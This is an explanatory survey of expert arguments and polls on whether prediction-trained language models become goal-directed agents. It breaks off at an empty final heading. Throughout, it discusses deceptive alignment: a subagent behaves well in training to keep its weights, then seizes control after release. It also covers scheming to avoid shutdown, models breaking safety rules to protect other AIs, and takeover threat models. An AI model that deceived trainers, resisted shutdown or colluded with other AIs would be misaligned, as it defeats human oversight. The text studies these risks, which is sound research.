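# Expert opinion on whether large-scale supervised learning produces AI agents that act on the world

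## The question and the terms it depends on

Developers build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by first training a neural network to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. Further training turns the model into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks such as fixing software. AI safety researchers disagree about to what extent the model is already an agent before this further training. Some expect that a model trained only to predict or imitate recorded data will, once it is large enough, come to choose its outputs for their effects on the world. Others think this is very unlikely, and expect agents to come from training that rewards results, from the tools that people attach to models, or from deliberate design.

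The disagreement matters in practice because, if prediction alone can produce an agent, a developer could make one by accident. If it cannot, a very capable predictor might serve as a scientific instrument, or as a check on other AI systems, without having aims of its own. A group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio hopes to build such a predictor, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls Scientist AI. Several researchers have estimated how likely supervised learning is to produce an agent, but both "agent" and "supervised learning" have broader and narrower senses, and an estimate can change a lot depending on which senses are used.

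### Training by prediction and training by results

In supervised learning, a model receives inputs paired with the right outputs, and training brings the model's own outputs closer to them. People may supply the right outputs, for example by tagging photographs with the names of animals. Self-supervised learning needs no tagging because the right outputs come from the data itself. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, give the example of a sentence with a gap, "I like ___ sprouts", in which the missing word is the answer. Language models in the GPT family are trained to predict the next word from the words so far. Imitation learning is supervised learning in which the right outputs are recorded actions, such as a driver's steering or a programmer's keystrokes. The categories overlap, since writing is also something people do, and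 Bengio and colleagues treat text prediction as a form of imitation. From here on, "supervised learning" covers all three unless the difference matters.

Suppose a model is being trained on the sentence "She put the kettle on the stove". Software splits the sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives the model everything before the last one. Suppose also that only three continuations are possible, and that the model gives "table" a probability of 0.5, "floor" 0.3 and "stove" 0.2. The loss, which is the number that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token. Here it is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. If the model had given "stove" 0.9, the loss would have been about 0.11. Gradient descent then adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to reduce the loss. Each probability is calculated from a score. The correct token's score gets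 an upward push equal to one minus its probability, here 0.8, and each wrong token's score gets a downward push equal to its probability. After one small step, the probability of "stove" might be 0.22 and the loss 1.51. Training repeats this over a vast number of tokens.

The word "stove" was in the file before the model produced anything, and the model's prediction doesn't change it. Somebody might later read the model's output and act on it, but nothing they do affects the loss.

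Reinforcement learning has no answer waiting in a file. The model produces an output, a person or program scores it, and the update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In its simplest version the change to the weights θ follows the rule

Δθ ∝ R · ∇ log p(output),

where p is the probability that the model gave to its own output and R is the score. Text prediction fits the same rule with two alterations: the "output" is the token from the file, and R is always 1. Everything that separates the methods therefore lies in where the output comes from and what R measures. R can depend on whether a program passed its tests, whether a human rater liked an answer, or whether a customer bought something. These are effects of the output, and through R they shape the model.

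In a borderline case under this rule, a developer lets a model attempt a thousand programming tasks, keeps the transcripts of the successful attempts, and trains the model on them by ordinary next-token prediction. Each update looks supervised, but the procedure is equivalent to setting R in the formula to 1 for success and 0 for failure, so it is reinforcement learning. The distinction depends on whether the effects of the model's outputs determined what it learned from.

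Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, make this a requirement called consequence-invariance. The objective and the updates must depend only on a fixed dataset and on prior assumptions, and the model's outputs in use must not feed back into its training. A developer who saves several versions of a model and keeps the one whose forecasts proved most accurate after release breaks this requirement, because a forecast can prove accurate by changing what happens. Bengio and colleagues allow the data for a later training run to include the observed results of a model's use as ordinary observations, but never as a signal for selecting the current model. Ordinary pretraining, the large first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, meets the requirement only roughly, because web pages collected after one model's release contain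 that model's outputs and people's responses to them.

Self-fulfilling forecasts are also a problem, even for a model trained on a fixed file. Suppose depositors trust a model's forecasts about their bank. If it forecasts collapse, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. If it forecasts survival, they leave their money there and the bank survives. Either forecast would come true if made, so the model can't be made to choose between them by rewarding accuracy. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues propose asking such a model what would happen if nobody saw its answer. Their 2026 design uses separate software, with explicit rules that people can audit, to choose among forecasts that would each come true if made.

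### Planning, goals and means

Something can have this kind of influence without being an agent, as a weather forecast does when it changes how many people carry umbrellas. Here, a world-affecting agent means an AI system that chooses its outputs for the effects they will have outside its own computation. "Agentic" is a looser term, and a system can be more or less agentic. Bengio and colleagues divide agency into intelligence (the ability to plan), goal-directedness (having a goal) and affordances (the range of actions open to the system). They argue that the dangers of losing control over an AI system require all three, so removing any one would prevent most of those dangers.

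A system can have some of the three without the others. A chess program plans well and prefers winning to losing, but its preference concerns only the board. A thermostat has a goal of sorts and the means to pursue it, but hardly plans at all. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a person with locked-in syndrome may be highly intelligent and want many things but have no means of acting on any of them. Giving a language model an email account adds means but not a goal, though it makes any goal the model has or is given more consequential.

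Goals are the hardest of the three to define. Bengio and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. On their account, a classifier trained with the ordinary logarithmic loss has no such preference, because its probabilities only follow the observations, but it does have one if its designers weight one class of image twice as heavily as another. They hold that a language model trained only to match the distribution of human text is not goal-directed by the same test.

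That test concerns what training requires. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) looks at behaviour instead. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that one may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it. Its measure compares how well two hypotheses predict a system's choices: that the system is pursuing a given goal, at whatever level of competence fits best, and that it is choosing at random. In the paper's example, a mouse has cheese to its left or its right. If the mouse runs towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best goal-based prediction has an average log-probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for random choice, and the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always flees the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure reflects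 how unlikely the result is to be an accident, regardless of whether the mouse runs towards the cheese or away from it.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system scores zero for any goal its choices cannot affect. This helps address a common reply in the debate, that a language model already has the goal of predicting the next token. In one sense it does, because its guess affects whether the guess is right, so a good predictor would score well for accuracy. But the model cannot change the file it is learning from, and accuracy on a fixed file does not depend on what happens outside it. The dispute is over goals about what happens to people, money, computers or the model itself.

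Definitions also differ on how lasting such a goal must be. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses "motivation" for any pattern in a model that favours actions the model predicts will lead to some result, even one as small as a closing bracket after an opening one. Bengio and colleagues say a goal also requires a persistent state that keeps track of it, so a model might have thousands of motivations in Redwood's sense without having a goal in theirs.

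### How a text predictor could come to act

The most direct way supervised learning could produce an agent is through imitation. People write with aims, so predicting their text well means predicting what someone with a given aim would write next. Bengio and colleagues point out that a language model learns to continue the text of every kind of writer in its data. A prompt then elicits a particular persona, which may have goals that the prompt never mentioned. The model's output is only text, but software can run it as a command. If the text so far records a system administrator's session, for example, the most likely next line might be a command to delete a folder of old logs. The model produces that line as a prediction of what the administrator would type, but software that runs it will delete the folder.

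*AI Safety* (2026) suggests that drives copied from human writing could explain why some current models break safety rules to protect other AI systems, even though doing so doesn't help with the user's task. This is a reasonable guess, but those models also went through later stages of training, and their conduct alone isn't enough to tell which stage produced it. The worry about copied drives is also why the Scientist AI design involves more than leaving the later stages off an ordinary language model. Bengio and colleagues would label most source text as somebody's claim, so that the model treats a sentence expressing a wish to survive as evidence about whoever wrote it rather than as a pattern to continue.

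Planning can also take place outside the model, in scaffolding, which is ordinary software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated calls. A program prompts the model for ten possible actions and for what would probably follow from each, carries out the one with the best forecast, adds the result to the next prompt and repeats. Each call is only a question about what is likely, and the goal is in the program's rule for choosing the best forecast. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn even Scientist AI into an agent in roughly this way, on purpose or by accident. A user can also skip the comparison of options by giving the model a document that opens with the desired outcome ("By Friday the shop had sold out") and letting it fill in the steps that led there.

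The contested route is for a goal to form inside the predictor. Training preserves whatever internal computation predicts well. A large network has limited capacity for each prediction, and it may predict better if it allocates that capacity by weighing likely results instead of following fixed rules. Some researchers think such computation could extend to weighing results in the outside world. Researchers call a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal a mesa-optimizer. "Deceptive alignment" is the case where such a model performs well in training so that training will not change its goal.

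Developers can also add reinforcement learning on top of prediction. One common form scores outputs using human ratings, so, as Bengio and colleagues note, it explicitly rewards outputs for their effect on the person judging them. The essay *Foom & Doom 2* argues that the main danger comes from reinforcement learning. It says imitation makes it easy to get helpful and honest behaviour from today's language models, and predicts that AI built on reinforcement learning will treat people as a resource to exploit.

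Of these routes, only a goal that forms inside the predictor comes entirely from supervised learning. In imitation, the goals come from the training data, but a prompt usually selects which of them appear. With scaffolding, supervised learning provides the ability, while people provide the goal and the means of pursuing it. An agent made by reinforcement learning does not count, however much it relies on earlier training in prediction. Instruction tuning is harder to classify. Bengio and colleagues list it among the things that make language models goal-directed, but its usual form is supervised, since the model learns to reproduce good answers that people have written to requests.

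### Three readings of the question

"Will large-scale supervised learning produce agents that act on the world?" can therefore mean any of the following.

- Reading A: prediction training alone creates goals of the model's own, about the world outside it.
- Reading B: a predictor acts as an agent when somebody prompts it or builds scaffolding around it, with no further training.
- Reading C: a pretrained model becomes an agent after reinforcement learning.

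The same person can give these very different probabilities without contradiction. Bengio and colleagues come close to doing so in a single passage, where they say that a model trained only on human text is not goal-directed, that suitable scaffolding can put it to goal-directed use, and that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning typically make it goal-directed. Reading B needs no unusual assumptions. Bommasani and colleagues had already described how GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, could perform a new task from a written description alone, although nobody had trained it to do so or expected that it could.

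Imitated drives can fall under either A or B. If a model schemes to avoid shutdown because its prompt resembles a story about a scheming machine, that belongs under B. If it schemed across many unrelated prompts that didn't suggest scheming, the drive would be hard to attribute to anyone but the model, and A would be the better label even though the drive began as a copy. A model that learns from recordings of people at work and then carries out a user's instructions also falls under B, provided nobody chose the recordings based on how well the model's own attempts had turned out.

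Most agents now in use combine B and C by adding scaffolding to a model trained with reinforcement learning, so their existence does not settle A.

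## Arguments for and against goals arising in a predictor

Most of the arguments about reading A (that prediction training alone gives a model goals about the outside world) first appeared in blog and forum posts, many of them written before ChatGPT existed. Arguments for this reading usually describe how a planner could form inside the model and take over its outputs. Critics usually reply that training would not favor such a planner, or would gradually remove it.

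### Convergent rationality

One very general argument for expecting goals is that as AI systems become more capable, they tend to become more like agents that choose actions for their consequences. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, called this the convergent rationality thesis in *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* (2019). He illustrated it with a classifier that learns to be accurate. Suppose one test photograph in ten is so blurred that it could equally well show a wolf or a husky. However much the classifier learns, it can't average more than 95%, but it could score 100% if it replaced the test set with clear pictures of huskies. A system that wanted accuracy for its own sake would prefer to do that. Krueger reported that in his experience ordinary classifiers don't, even when they have the chance. A strong version of the thesis predicts that they would start to do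 so with enough capacity and enough pressure from training.

Krueger suspected that the strong version was wrong. A system that already reasons about consequences might get better at it, but he thought there could be a level it would never reach unless it started there, much as repeatedly adding one to a number never produces infinity. He also saw rationality as largely a design choice, since developers can build a system that considers only its current decision. However, he thought the argument for mesa-optimizers was broadly correct. According to that argument, the simplest way to solve a complex enough task may be to create something more agent-like to solve it, and a large enough model could do this internally.

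He also suspected that different levels of worry about the thesis explained many other disagreements over AI risk. His impression was that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had long warned of such risks, strongly believed the thesis, while many machine learning researchers attributed it to anthropomorphism and ignorance of how real systems work.

People replying to the post disagreed about what the thesis was and whether it was true. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, expected advanced systems to be goal-directed because people have goals and know how to build goal-directed systems to serve them. He gave Google Maps as an example of a system that needn't be goal-directed. When Krueger explained that he meant something other than deliberate design, Shah suspected that the thesis was false. Steven Byrnes had never seen anyone argue for Krueger's version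 of it, and he too thought the danger lay in what people would build, on purpose or by mistake. These are mostly reasons to expect agents under reading C or from deliberate design, so they barely change an estimate for reading A. Krueger also thought that the incentive to build agents was the larger source of risk.

Abram Demski didn't hold the thesis, although the case for mesa-optimizers had brought him closer to it. He argued that even a 1% chance of the thesis being true would have most of the practical consequences it would have if true. Two people could therefore assign very different probabilities to reading A and still want the same precautions.

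Other commenters recalled a simulated robot at OpenAI that seemed to store information in the position of its arms, because its controller had no memory. Training had apparently produced an ability that the designers left out. But the robot learned by reinforcement, so its arm movements could affect its score. A model that learns from a fixed file has no similar way to affect its score.

### What a good imitator would do

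In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*, November 2025), Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind argue that an advanced imitator of people would probably not cause human extinction. They examine six arguments that imitation leads to disaster and reject them all. Their conclusion is narrower than a denial of reading A, since a model could have a goal of its own without threatening anybody. But most of the arguments they reject involve a goal-directed process inside the model, so their replies are also relevant to reading A.

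One argument against goals arising in a predictor is that training works to remove differences between the model and the people it is supposed to imitate. Nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did would let it die out, so a model that did both would be easy to tell apart from a person.

In an online discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, a commenter named Matthew agreed that imitators of people would be safe, but not for this reason. He suggested that nobody may have taken over the world only because nobody could, which would make history poor evidence of what a person, or an imitation of one, would do with the ability. Another participant replied that few people want so much power. Matthew said he would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people were willing to take $10 trillion without broad consent, given the chance. He thought imitators would be safe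 mainly because they would lack godlike powers.

Researchers disagree about whether imitation limits a model's abilities. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, see no reason to expect a pure imitator to surpass the people it learned from. Bengio and colleagues (2025) think it could, because a language model draws on almost everything people have written, can use search software and other tools, and can run as millions of copies that exchange information quickly. Cohen co-wrote the 2025 paper, so a researcher can evidently give a low estimate of extinction from imitation and still be seriously concerned about the drives a model might copy.

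In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed an imitator that deliberately underestimates the probability of each human action and asks the human for help with the remaining probability. For example, if its estimates for the three available actions were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, it would ask one time in ten. They proved that if an event would be unlikely with the human acting throughout, there is an upper limit on its probability with the imitator acting instead, and that the requests for help rapidly become rarer. Ordinary pretraining includes no such requests, so the theorem is evidence that safe imitation is possible, but not that language models imitate safely.

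### The attention director

Cohen and Hutter restate the six arguments in their own words, partly because some of the originals leave gaps. The first comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since before most of the field existed, and dates from 2008:

1. To imitate people is to predict what they would do.
2. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about what to attend to and what to think about.
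3. Those decisions serve a goal, namely an accurate prediction.
4. Most goals are easiest to achieve after taking control of humanity and its resources.
5. The part of the model that makes the decisions will recognise this and act on it.

Yudkowsky's post, *Dreams of Friendliness*, opens with the general rule that a superintelligence will find ways to achieve its goals that its designers didn't anticipate. Here the goal is accuracy, and the unanticipated way to achieve it involves taking over the world.

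Cohen and Hutter call the part that makes the decisions the subagent. They note that an accurate prediction is a very short-term goal, for which conquest is not much help, but their main reply concerns the model the subagent needs of what follows from each choice in order to choose well. In what they call Model N, a choice affects only the rest of the current computation, which ends in a more or less accurate prediction. In Model M, a choice changes the state of a physical computer on Earth, which may then affect other things on Earth.

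Model N is all the subagent needs to decide whether to spend effort on a sentence's grammar or on working out who is speaking. Both models also fit the past equally well, because the subagent's choices have never had a visible effect outside the computation before it finished. Engineers design computers so that a program's internal steps don't affect the computer's surroundings, and whatever happens after the prediction is irrelevant to a subagent whose only goal is to get this prediction right. Occam's razor therefore favours Model N, which is simpler, and a subagent that uses it has no reason to look for ways of influencing the world.

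Cohen and Hutter argue that Model M requires more than the knowledge of Earth a predictor needs to predict what people write, even though Earth contains the computer, because a description of Earth covers only what actually happens. The record of a chess game likewise includes every move the players made, but not what would have followed from a different one. An agent that compares options needs a model that takes each option as an input, and the laws of physics don't determine where the input goes. Even in a detailed simulation of a city's traffic, someone has to specify which car the player's steering wheel controls. Similarly, Model M has to connect the subagent's choices to particular memory cells in a particular machine. A predictor could therefore know that language models exist, and even that they influence people, without any part of it treating its own choices as causes of events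 in the world.

This greatly weakens step 5, at least for a subagent whose only goal is the current prediction. It is less decisive for a predictor whose data describes systems like itself. Web pages now describe how language models run, what hardware they use, and what happened when people acted on their answers, which should make the missing connection easier to specify. Hubinger and colleagues treat a similar danger as an open question. They worry that a model that manages its own computing resources might come to treat the rest of the world as one of those resources. They think an agent can have the right boundary between itself and the world, but that it would be hard to tell from its behaviour whether it does. They hope either that the right boundary is the more natural one, or that researchers will be able to check by examining the model's internals. If Cohen and Hutter's argument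 from simplicity holds for real networks, it is a reason to think the right boundary is more natural.

### Demons, optimal planners, stories and subroutines

In 2016, Paul Christiano made an argument about an idealised predictor that weighs every possible explanation of its data and favours the shortest. Cohen and Hutter call this the Cartesian demon argument, after Descartes's worry that a demon might be feeding him false experiences.

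1. A good predictor takes seriously any simple explanation that fits its past data.
2. In some of these explanations, intelligent beings in another universe broadcast the data.
3. The beings do so because they suspect that a predictor somewhere is simulating them, and they want to influence the world it belongs to. They sample important and exploitable worlds at random, and one of the samples happens to match ours.
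4. The idea of intelligent beings promoting their interests is simple, so the predictor gives the explanation real weight.
5. It then repeats whatever they broadcast next, including a well-timed error that helps them to take control here.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings are unnecessary. If the beings sample from important and exploitable worlds, a shorter explanation is that the data come from a random world of that sort. Christiano had suggested that ordinary explanations could be improved on because they must specify where in the world the data were collected. But the beings must identify the same place, so including them doesn't shorten the explanation.

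Bengio and colleagues give a related answer in their 2025 paper. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior probability, so ten bits of hidden agenda reduce it by a factor of 1,024. That calculation assumes the agenda is added to an otherwise ordinary theory, but Christiano claims that the theory with the beings in it might be shorter overall. He considers his argument possibly but not probably correct for the systems people will actually build. Cohen and Hutter say they have struggled to establish whether he accepts their point about location. Hubinger and colleagues also still have a version of the worry. They would prefer a predictor whose assumptions rule out simulated sources for its data, but they suspect that one without such assumptions is simpler. Christiano's argument probably deserves less weight than the others, because a real network would have trouble modelling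 another universe in useful detail.

Krueger's other post of 2019, *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, stays closer to ordinary machine learning. In Cohen and Hutter's version, the simplicity of optimality argument runs as follows:

1. Achieving something in the best possible way is often a simpler idea than achieving it as a person would.
2. An imitator will find that some recorded human actions are most simply described as the best way of achieving some result.
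3. In similar situations it will pursue that result in the best possible way, not in the human way.
4. The best possible way usually involves taking control of humanity and its resources.

They reply that no person has ever pursued anything in the way step 4 describes, so the records make it easy to distinguish human planning from optimal planning. An author may spend hours on the wording of a paper, but doesn't try to seize the world's resources to make sure it is right. The model must also account for all its data at once, and the theory that people always act like people is simpler than one that adds three situations in which they act optimally.

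That is a good answer to steps 2 and 3 as written. But Krueger's own summary of his post makes a more modest claim, that a competent imitator of human decisions should recover something like the planning process behind them, which makes imitation especially likely to produce mesa-optimizers. Cohen and Hutter show only that an imitator would have no reason to plan for conquest, which leaves open whether it would contain a planner. One commenter on Krueger's post thought such systems might end up behaving as if they wanted to influence the world, depending on the task and on details such as how developers choose among models.

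The character destiny argument comes from a 2022 short story by the writer Gwern Branwen, who thought its events plausible enough to discuss but not likely.

1. A model that imitates human text comes to believe that its recent outputs belong to the origin story of a superintelligent AI.
2. It continues the story as it expects such stories to go.
3. Such stories end with the AI taking over and causing human extinction, so the model does the same.

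Cohen and Hutter say that step 1 won't normally happen, because human text is better explained by the truth, which is that people on Earth wrote it. Somebody could cause it deliberately with a suitable prompt, but the model would still be imitating a human author, who doesn't know how to take over the world. If a novelist typed a villain's schemes into a document connected to the internet, the schemes would still fail.

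This last point depends on the supposed author being human. Hubinger and colleagues worry more about a predictor that takes the author to be another AI. As AI systems come to reason better than people, a prompt that calls for excellent reasoning becomes stronger evidence that a machine wrote what follows, and the model may then predict what a dangerous machine would write. This danger is more realistic than the one in Branwen's story, but it mainly supports reading B, as does other behaviour that a prompt suggests.

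Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a social media post in 2023, which Cohen and Hutter turn into the rational subroutine argument:

1. If an imitator can simulate people working out how to reach their ends, the ability to do such reasoning exists somewhere inside it.
2. The subroutine that does the reasoning will probably discover that controlling people is the best way to reach its ends, and will do so.

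The sentence they cite from Yudkowsky makes only the first claim, which is hard to deny. Their reply addresses the second. A planning subroutine takes a goal, a list of available actions and a model of what those actions do, and returns a plan. If it works out which emails and bank transfers would get a batch of computers manufactured, no computers are made unless something sends the emails and moves the money. Producing the plan would also carry it out only if the available actions were changes to the memory cells where the subroutine stores its answer, and imitating a person never requires such a plan.

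The reply is a persuasive account of what happens inside the model. But scaffolding supplies the missing connection from outside, since its purpose is to send the emails and move the money. A person who fully accepts the reply can still give reading B a probability near one.

### Deceptive alignment

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and four co-authors described how a model could behave well in training for reasons of its own. Applied to an imitator, the argument becomes:

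1. One kind of network that fits the records works out how a person would act and outputs the result.
2. Another kind, which might fit them equally well, contains a subagent that has its own goal and controls the output.
3. The subagent believes that it is running on a machine on Earth, that its outputs in training determine how its weights will change, and that its outputs after release will affect the world.
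4. It therefore imitates people well in training, so that its weights stay as they are.
5. After release, it takes control of humanity to pursue its goal.

The 2019 paper claims only that this might happen, not that training favours the deceptive network. Cohen and Hutter point out that its examples are about reinforcement learning, and that an argument by example doesn't extend to methods the examples leave out. Hubinger maintains that the argument applies to any kind of training. They therefore disagree about whether its steps still hold when the model's only task is to match recorded data.

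Cohen and Hutter's first objection is to step 3, and it extends their reply about the attention director. A subagent that helps with prediction needs to know how the world affects the text, but not how the text it produces affects the world. It also doesn't need to believe that anything exists after the current computation ends and the weights change, or that it remains the same subagent after an update and so has a future to protect. It could do its job equally well if it treated each prediction as its whole existence. Many planning programs work well without any concept of what they are. Each extra belief makes the deceptive network more complicated, and so less likely to emerge than the argument assumes.

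Hubinger and colleagues accept part of this in their 2023 paper. They agree that understanding its own situation helps a text predictor little at first, so there could be a long safe period before this understanding develops, but they expect that period to end. A model can better predict research papers about AI if it draws on knowledge of how it works, and better predict the actions of AI companies if it understands how their models work. Recognising its own earlier output also helps when some of that output is in the file. This knowledge does not give a predictor a reason to protect its weights, but it is much of what step 3 requires. That step remains in dispute, and views about it probably account for much of the difference between high and low estimates.

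The second objection is that the subagent couldn't survive training even if it wanted to. The deceptive network must contain a part that works out what a person would do, because otherwise the network would not fit the records. During training, the subagent's only useful job is to let that part's answer through, which Cohen and Hutter say a rock could do.

Suppose the imitating part of a model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.9, and a subagent controls a gate that passes this prediction on with strength g, between 0 and 1. If the subagent's alternative gives the correct word no probability, the model's probability for it is 0.9g and the loss is −ln(0.9g). The loss is lowest when the gate is fully open, so training pushes g towards 1 on every example. Training could then replace a subagent that always opens the gate with a constant, which needs very few weights.

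Cohen and Hutter argue that the updates to the subagent's weights are very unlikely to be exactly zero, and that a subagent with only one acceptable choice cannot steer them. In the example, however, if the gate is a standard smooth switch, the push on it is proportional to 1 − g, so it is only a tenth as strong at g = 0.99 as at g = 0.9. Training may therefore put very little pressure through the gate on a subagent that reliably keeps it open.

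Other pressures would still act on it. Developers commonly shrink every weight slightly at each training step, which erodes weights that do nothing useful. At 0.01% a step, an idle weight would halve in about 7,000 steps. Training can also reduce the loss by reusing the same capacity for something more useful, such as recognising exceptions. Cohen and Hutter rely mainly on this second pressure. How quickly capacity would be reused depends on how scarce it is, which may change as networks grow.

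The subagent might also share its weights with the imitating part. Cohen and Hutter expect the subagent's private use of them to fade as the shared weights specialise in imitation. They compare this with a network that learns to name the subject of a picture and the artist behind a recording, and later trains only on pictures. Its skill with recordings will fade as its weights specialise in pictures.

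Unlike the recordings, planning remains necessary for a text predictor, because predicting people requires following their plans. Hubinger and colleagues infer that a large language model will contain machinery for long-term planning, even if it uses that machinery only to predict, and that gradient descent might repurpose it fairly easily. On this view, the only part that prediction doesn't need is whatever connects the planner to a goal of the model's own. If that connection is small, training might easily remove it or create it. Cohen and Hutter say that their argument from gradients isn't conclusive and depends on the design of the network. They put more trust in arguments that would hold for any design, which makes their objection to step 3 the more important of the two.

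### Why prediction may be the easier case

Hubinger and colleagues are less confident than Cohen and Hutter, but they also consider deceptive alignment much less likely in a predictor than in most other systems. Hubinger, the lead author of the 2019 paper, is the person most closely associated with the argument they are qualifying.

One argument that a predictor is less likely to become deceptive is that its training goal is simple. Suppose a developer instead trains a model to satisfy human preferences. Even a model that understands the world very well needs a lot more information to identify what satisfies them. A simple goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, needs less. If training favours simple solutions, it may favour a model that has the paperclip goal and works out that it must please people for now. When the training goal is to predict the next word, the deceptive model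 mostly loses this advantage. Nearly all the difficulty is in understanding the world, which both models must do, and the goal of prediction adds very little.

A predictor needs some specification of what it is predicting, which adds to its complexity. Hubinger and colleagues compare a language model's source of data to a camera, meaning the whole process by which events lead people to write and some of that writing ends up in the training data. In familiar cases, the model can learn how this process works from the data. In unfamiliar ones, such as a future in which nobody is collecting web pages, there are many ways to extend the pattern, and an honest predictor must have one of them built in. A deceptive model can skip this and produce whatever would bring it the most power, but it needs its own camera to define its goal, such as one that counts paperclips. Hubinger and colleagues think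 the relative complexity of the two cameras largely determines which kind of model is more likely, and they suggest collecting data as simply as possible to favor an honest predictor.

They also point out that ordinary pretraining rewards each prediction separately. A model that cared about its accuracy over years might make a bad prediction now if that would make later ones easier, or might try to make the world more predictable. Pretraining gives a model no incentive to do either, so the long-term concern that deception requires would have to arise separately.

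Hubinger and colleagues argue that some risks remain even without deception. A capable predictor might search through possible programs to solve a hard problem, and then run one that has harmful goals. A pure predictor has no reason to avoid this, whereas an agent that shared human values would try to. The danger also grows if developers add reinforcement learning. At first, a model rewarded for helpfulness may predict what a helpful person would write. But because it no longer has to predict everyone else, training could discard the rest of the simulation and keep only the planner at its core. Hubinger and colleagues are unsure how often this happens. They suggest mixing ordinary prediction into the later training, so that the model must still be able to predict everyone.

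### Designing a predictor without a stake

Bengio and colleagues agree with Cohen and Hutter that a very capable system can predict agents without being one. They doubt that ordinary language model training reliably produces such a system, because the model copies drives from people and is then trained on human ratings. With their Scientist AI design, they try to remove each of these sources of goals separately.

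The earlier version, from 2025, adds several restrictions to the use of a fixed training file. The model keeps no memory between questions, so it has nowhere to store a continuing plan. Users are also meant to avoid questions whose premises contradict what the model has learned. The probability of an answer Y given a premise X is the probability of both divided by the probability of X. If X is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, and every answer satisfies the training objective equally well. Bengio and colleagues worry that a model with a hidden goal could then choose its answers to influence people.

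The 2026 paper adds a formal argument. Bengio and colleagues suppose that software checks each answer before release and withholds it if the model predicts too much harm. To cause a disaster that takes many steps, the model would have to underestimate the harm again and again, in a coordinated way. They group possible predictors by their loss, so that each group contains models that fit the data about equally well, and prove that

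probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. If R were one in a trillion and C were a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

Those numbers are only illustrative, and Bengio and colleagues give no measured values for either factor. They argue that R is tiny because few of the many ways to be wrong are coordinated towards a particular harm. They argue that C is modest because nothing in training rewards the consequences of an answer, so training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is a proof. They acknowledge that R could be much larger if the errors needed for harm barely affected the loss. This could be so if, as Hubinger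 and colleagues suspect, every good predictor of people contains a planner that is easy to repurpose. Bengio and colleagues propose comparing models with the same loss to see whether any quantity that affects training, such as the size of the gradients, predicts which of them behave dangerously. If one does, C may be large.

The guarantee also doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse, or agents that people build around the predictor. More fundamentally, it doesn't apply to today's language models, because it assumes training data labelled in the way the Scientist AI design requires. Bengio and colleagues specify what the labelling software must achieve but don't provide a finished version. They say that starting from an existing language model could be a useful experiment, but they want to train the predictor from scratch because the guarantee requires labelled data throughout training.

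Developers rarely leave a predictor as it is. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, including Bengio, 2025) describes all leading language models as reinforcement learning agents that developers penalise for straying from a purely predictive model. The paper shows that this penalty can be unreliable for restraining advanced agents. Even if reading A is false and the original predictor has no goals, its good behaviour may not carry over to the agent that developers make from it.

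## Probabilities that researchers have stated

No one seems to have polled AI safety researchers on whether training by prediction alone gives a model its own goals about the outside world (reading A). The estimates come from individuals, mostly in forum comments or as one step in an argument about catastrophe. Few people gave a number, and most of the numbers given were for a different question.

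### The nearest polls

In November 2020, users of LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of this debate, could enter probabilities for a series of questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI). One was whether AGI would come from deep learning with only small variations. The example given was a larger GPT with reinforcement learning added, so a high probability would support reading C, in which further training makes the agent. Another question was about a serious accident caused by an AI that only pretended to be aligned, but it didn't specify how the AI had been trained.

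Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, gave a 53% chance that AGI would cause an existential catastrophe, and 93% if the people then working on alignment stopped. Someone could give both estimates and still think there was no chance that large-scale supervised learning produces agents that act on the world, if they expected companies to build the dangerous agents with reinforcement learning.

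Two polls from 2026 seem closer to the question. In June, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026), in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, invited readers of the EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement, to say how far they agreed with several statements, including that robust alignment requires developers to intervene during pretraining. That statement is about what developers need to do, and Brazilek explained that "disagree" covered both people who thought later training was enough and people who thought alignment needed entirely new methods.

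A panel of 15 people, including the blogger Scott Alexander and the philosopher Jeff Sebo, took the next poll, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, before it opened to forum readers. The organisers described the panel as alignment researchers and planned to compare its answers with the readers'. Respondents gave their percentage credence in each statement, including "Most current evidence of misalignment is actually models role-playing a misaligned AI". The organisers used "role-playing" to mean that a model was acting out a persona suggested by the setup, or had misunderstood the task, and did not have stable goals across contexts.

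This is nearly the distinction between a model's own goal and one that the prompt supplies. But respondents could disagree without believing A, because the models had also been trained with reinforcement learning, which could have produced any stable goals they had. Respondents who agreed might still have expected A to come true in larger models, since the statement covers only current evidence. Some readers also doubted that the answers would be informative. Vasco Grilo wrote that his own could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions, and another commenter called the role-playing statement meaningless, arguing that language models have no separate mode for role-play.

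### Estimates for prediction alone

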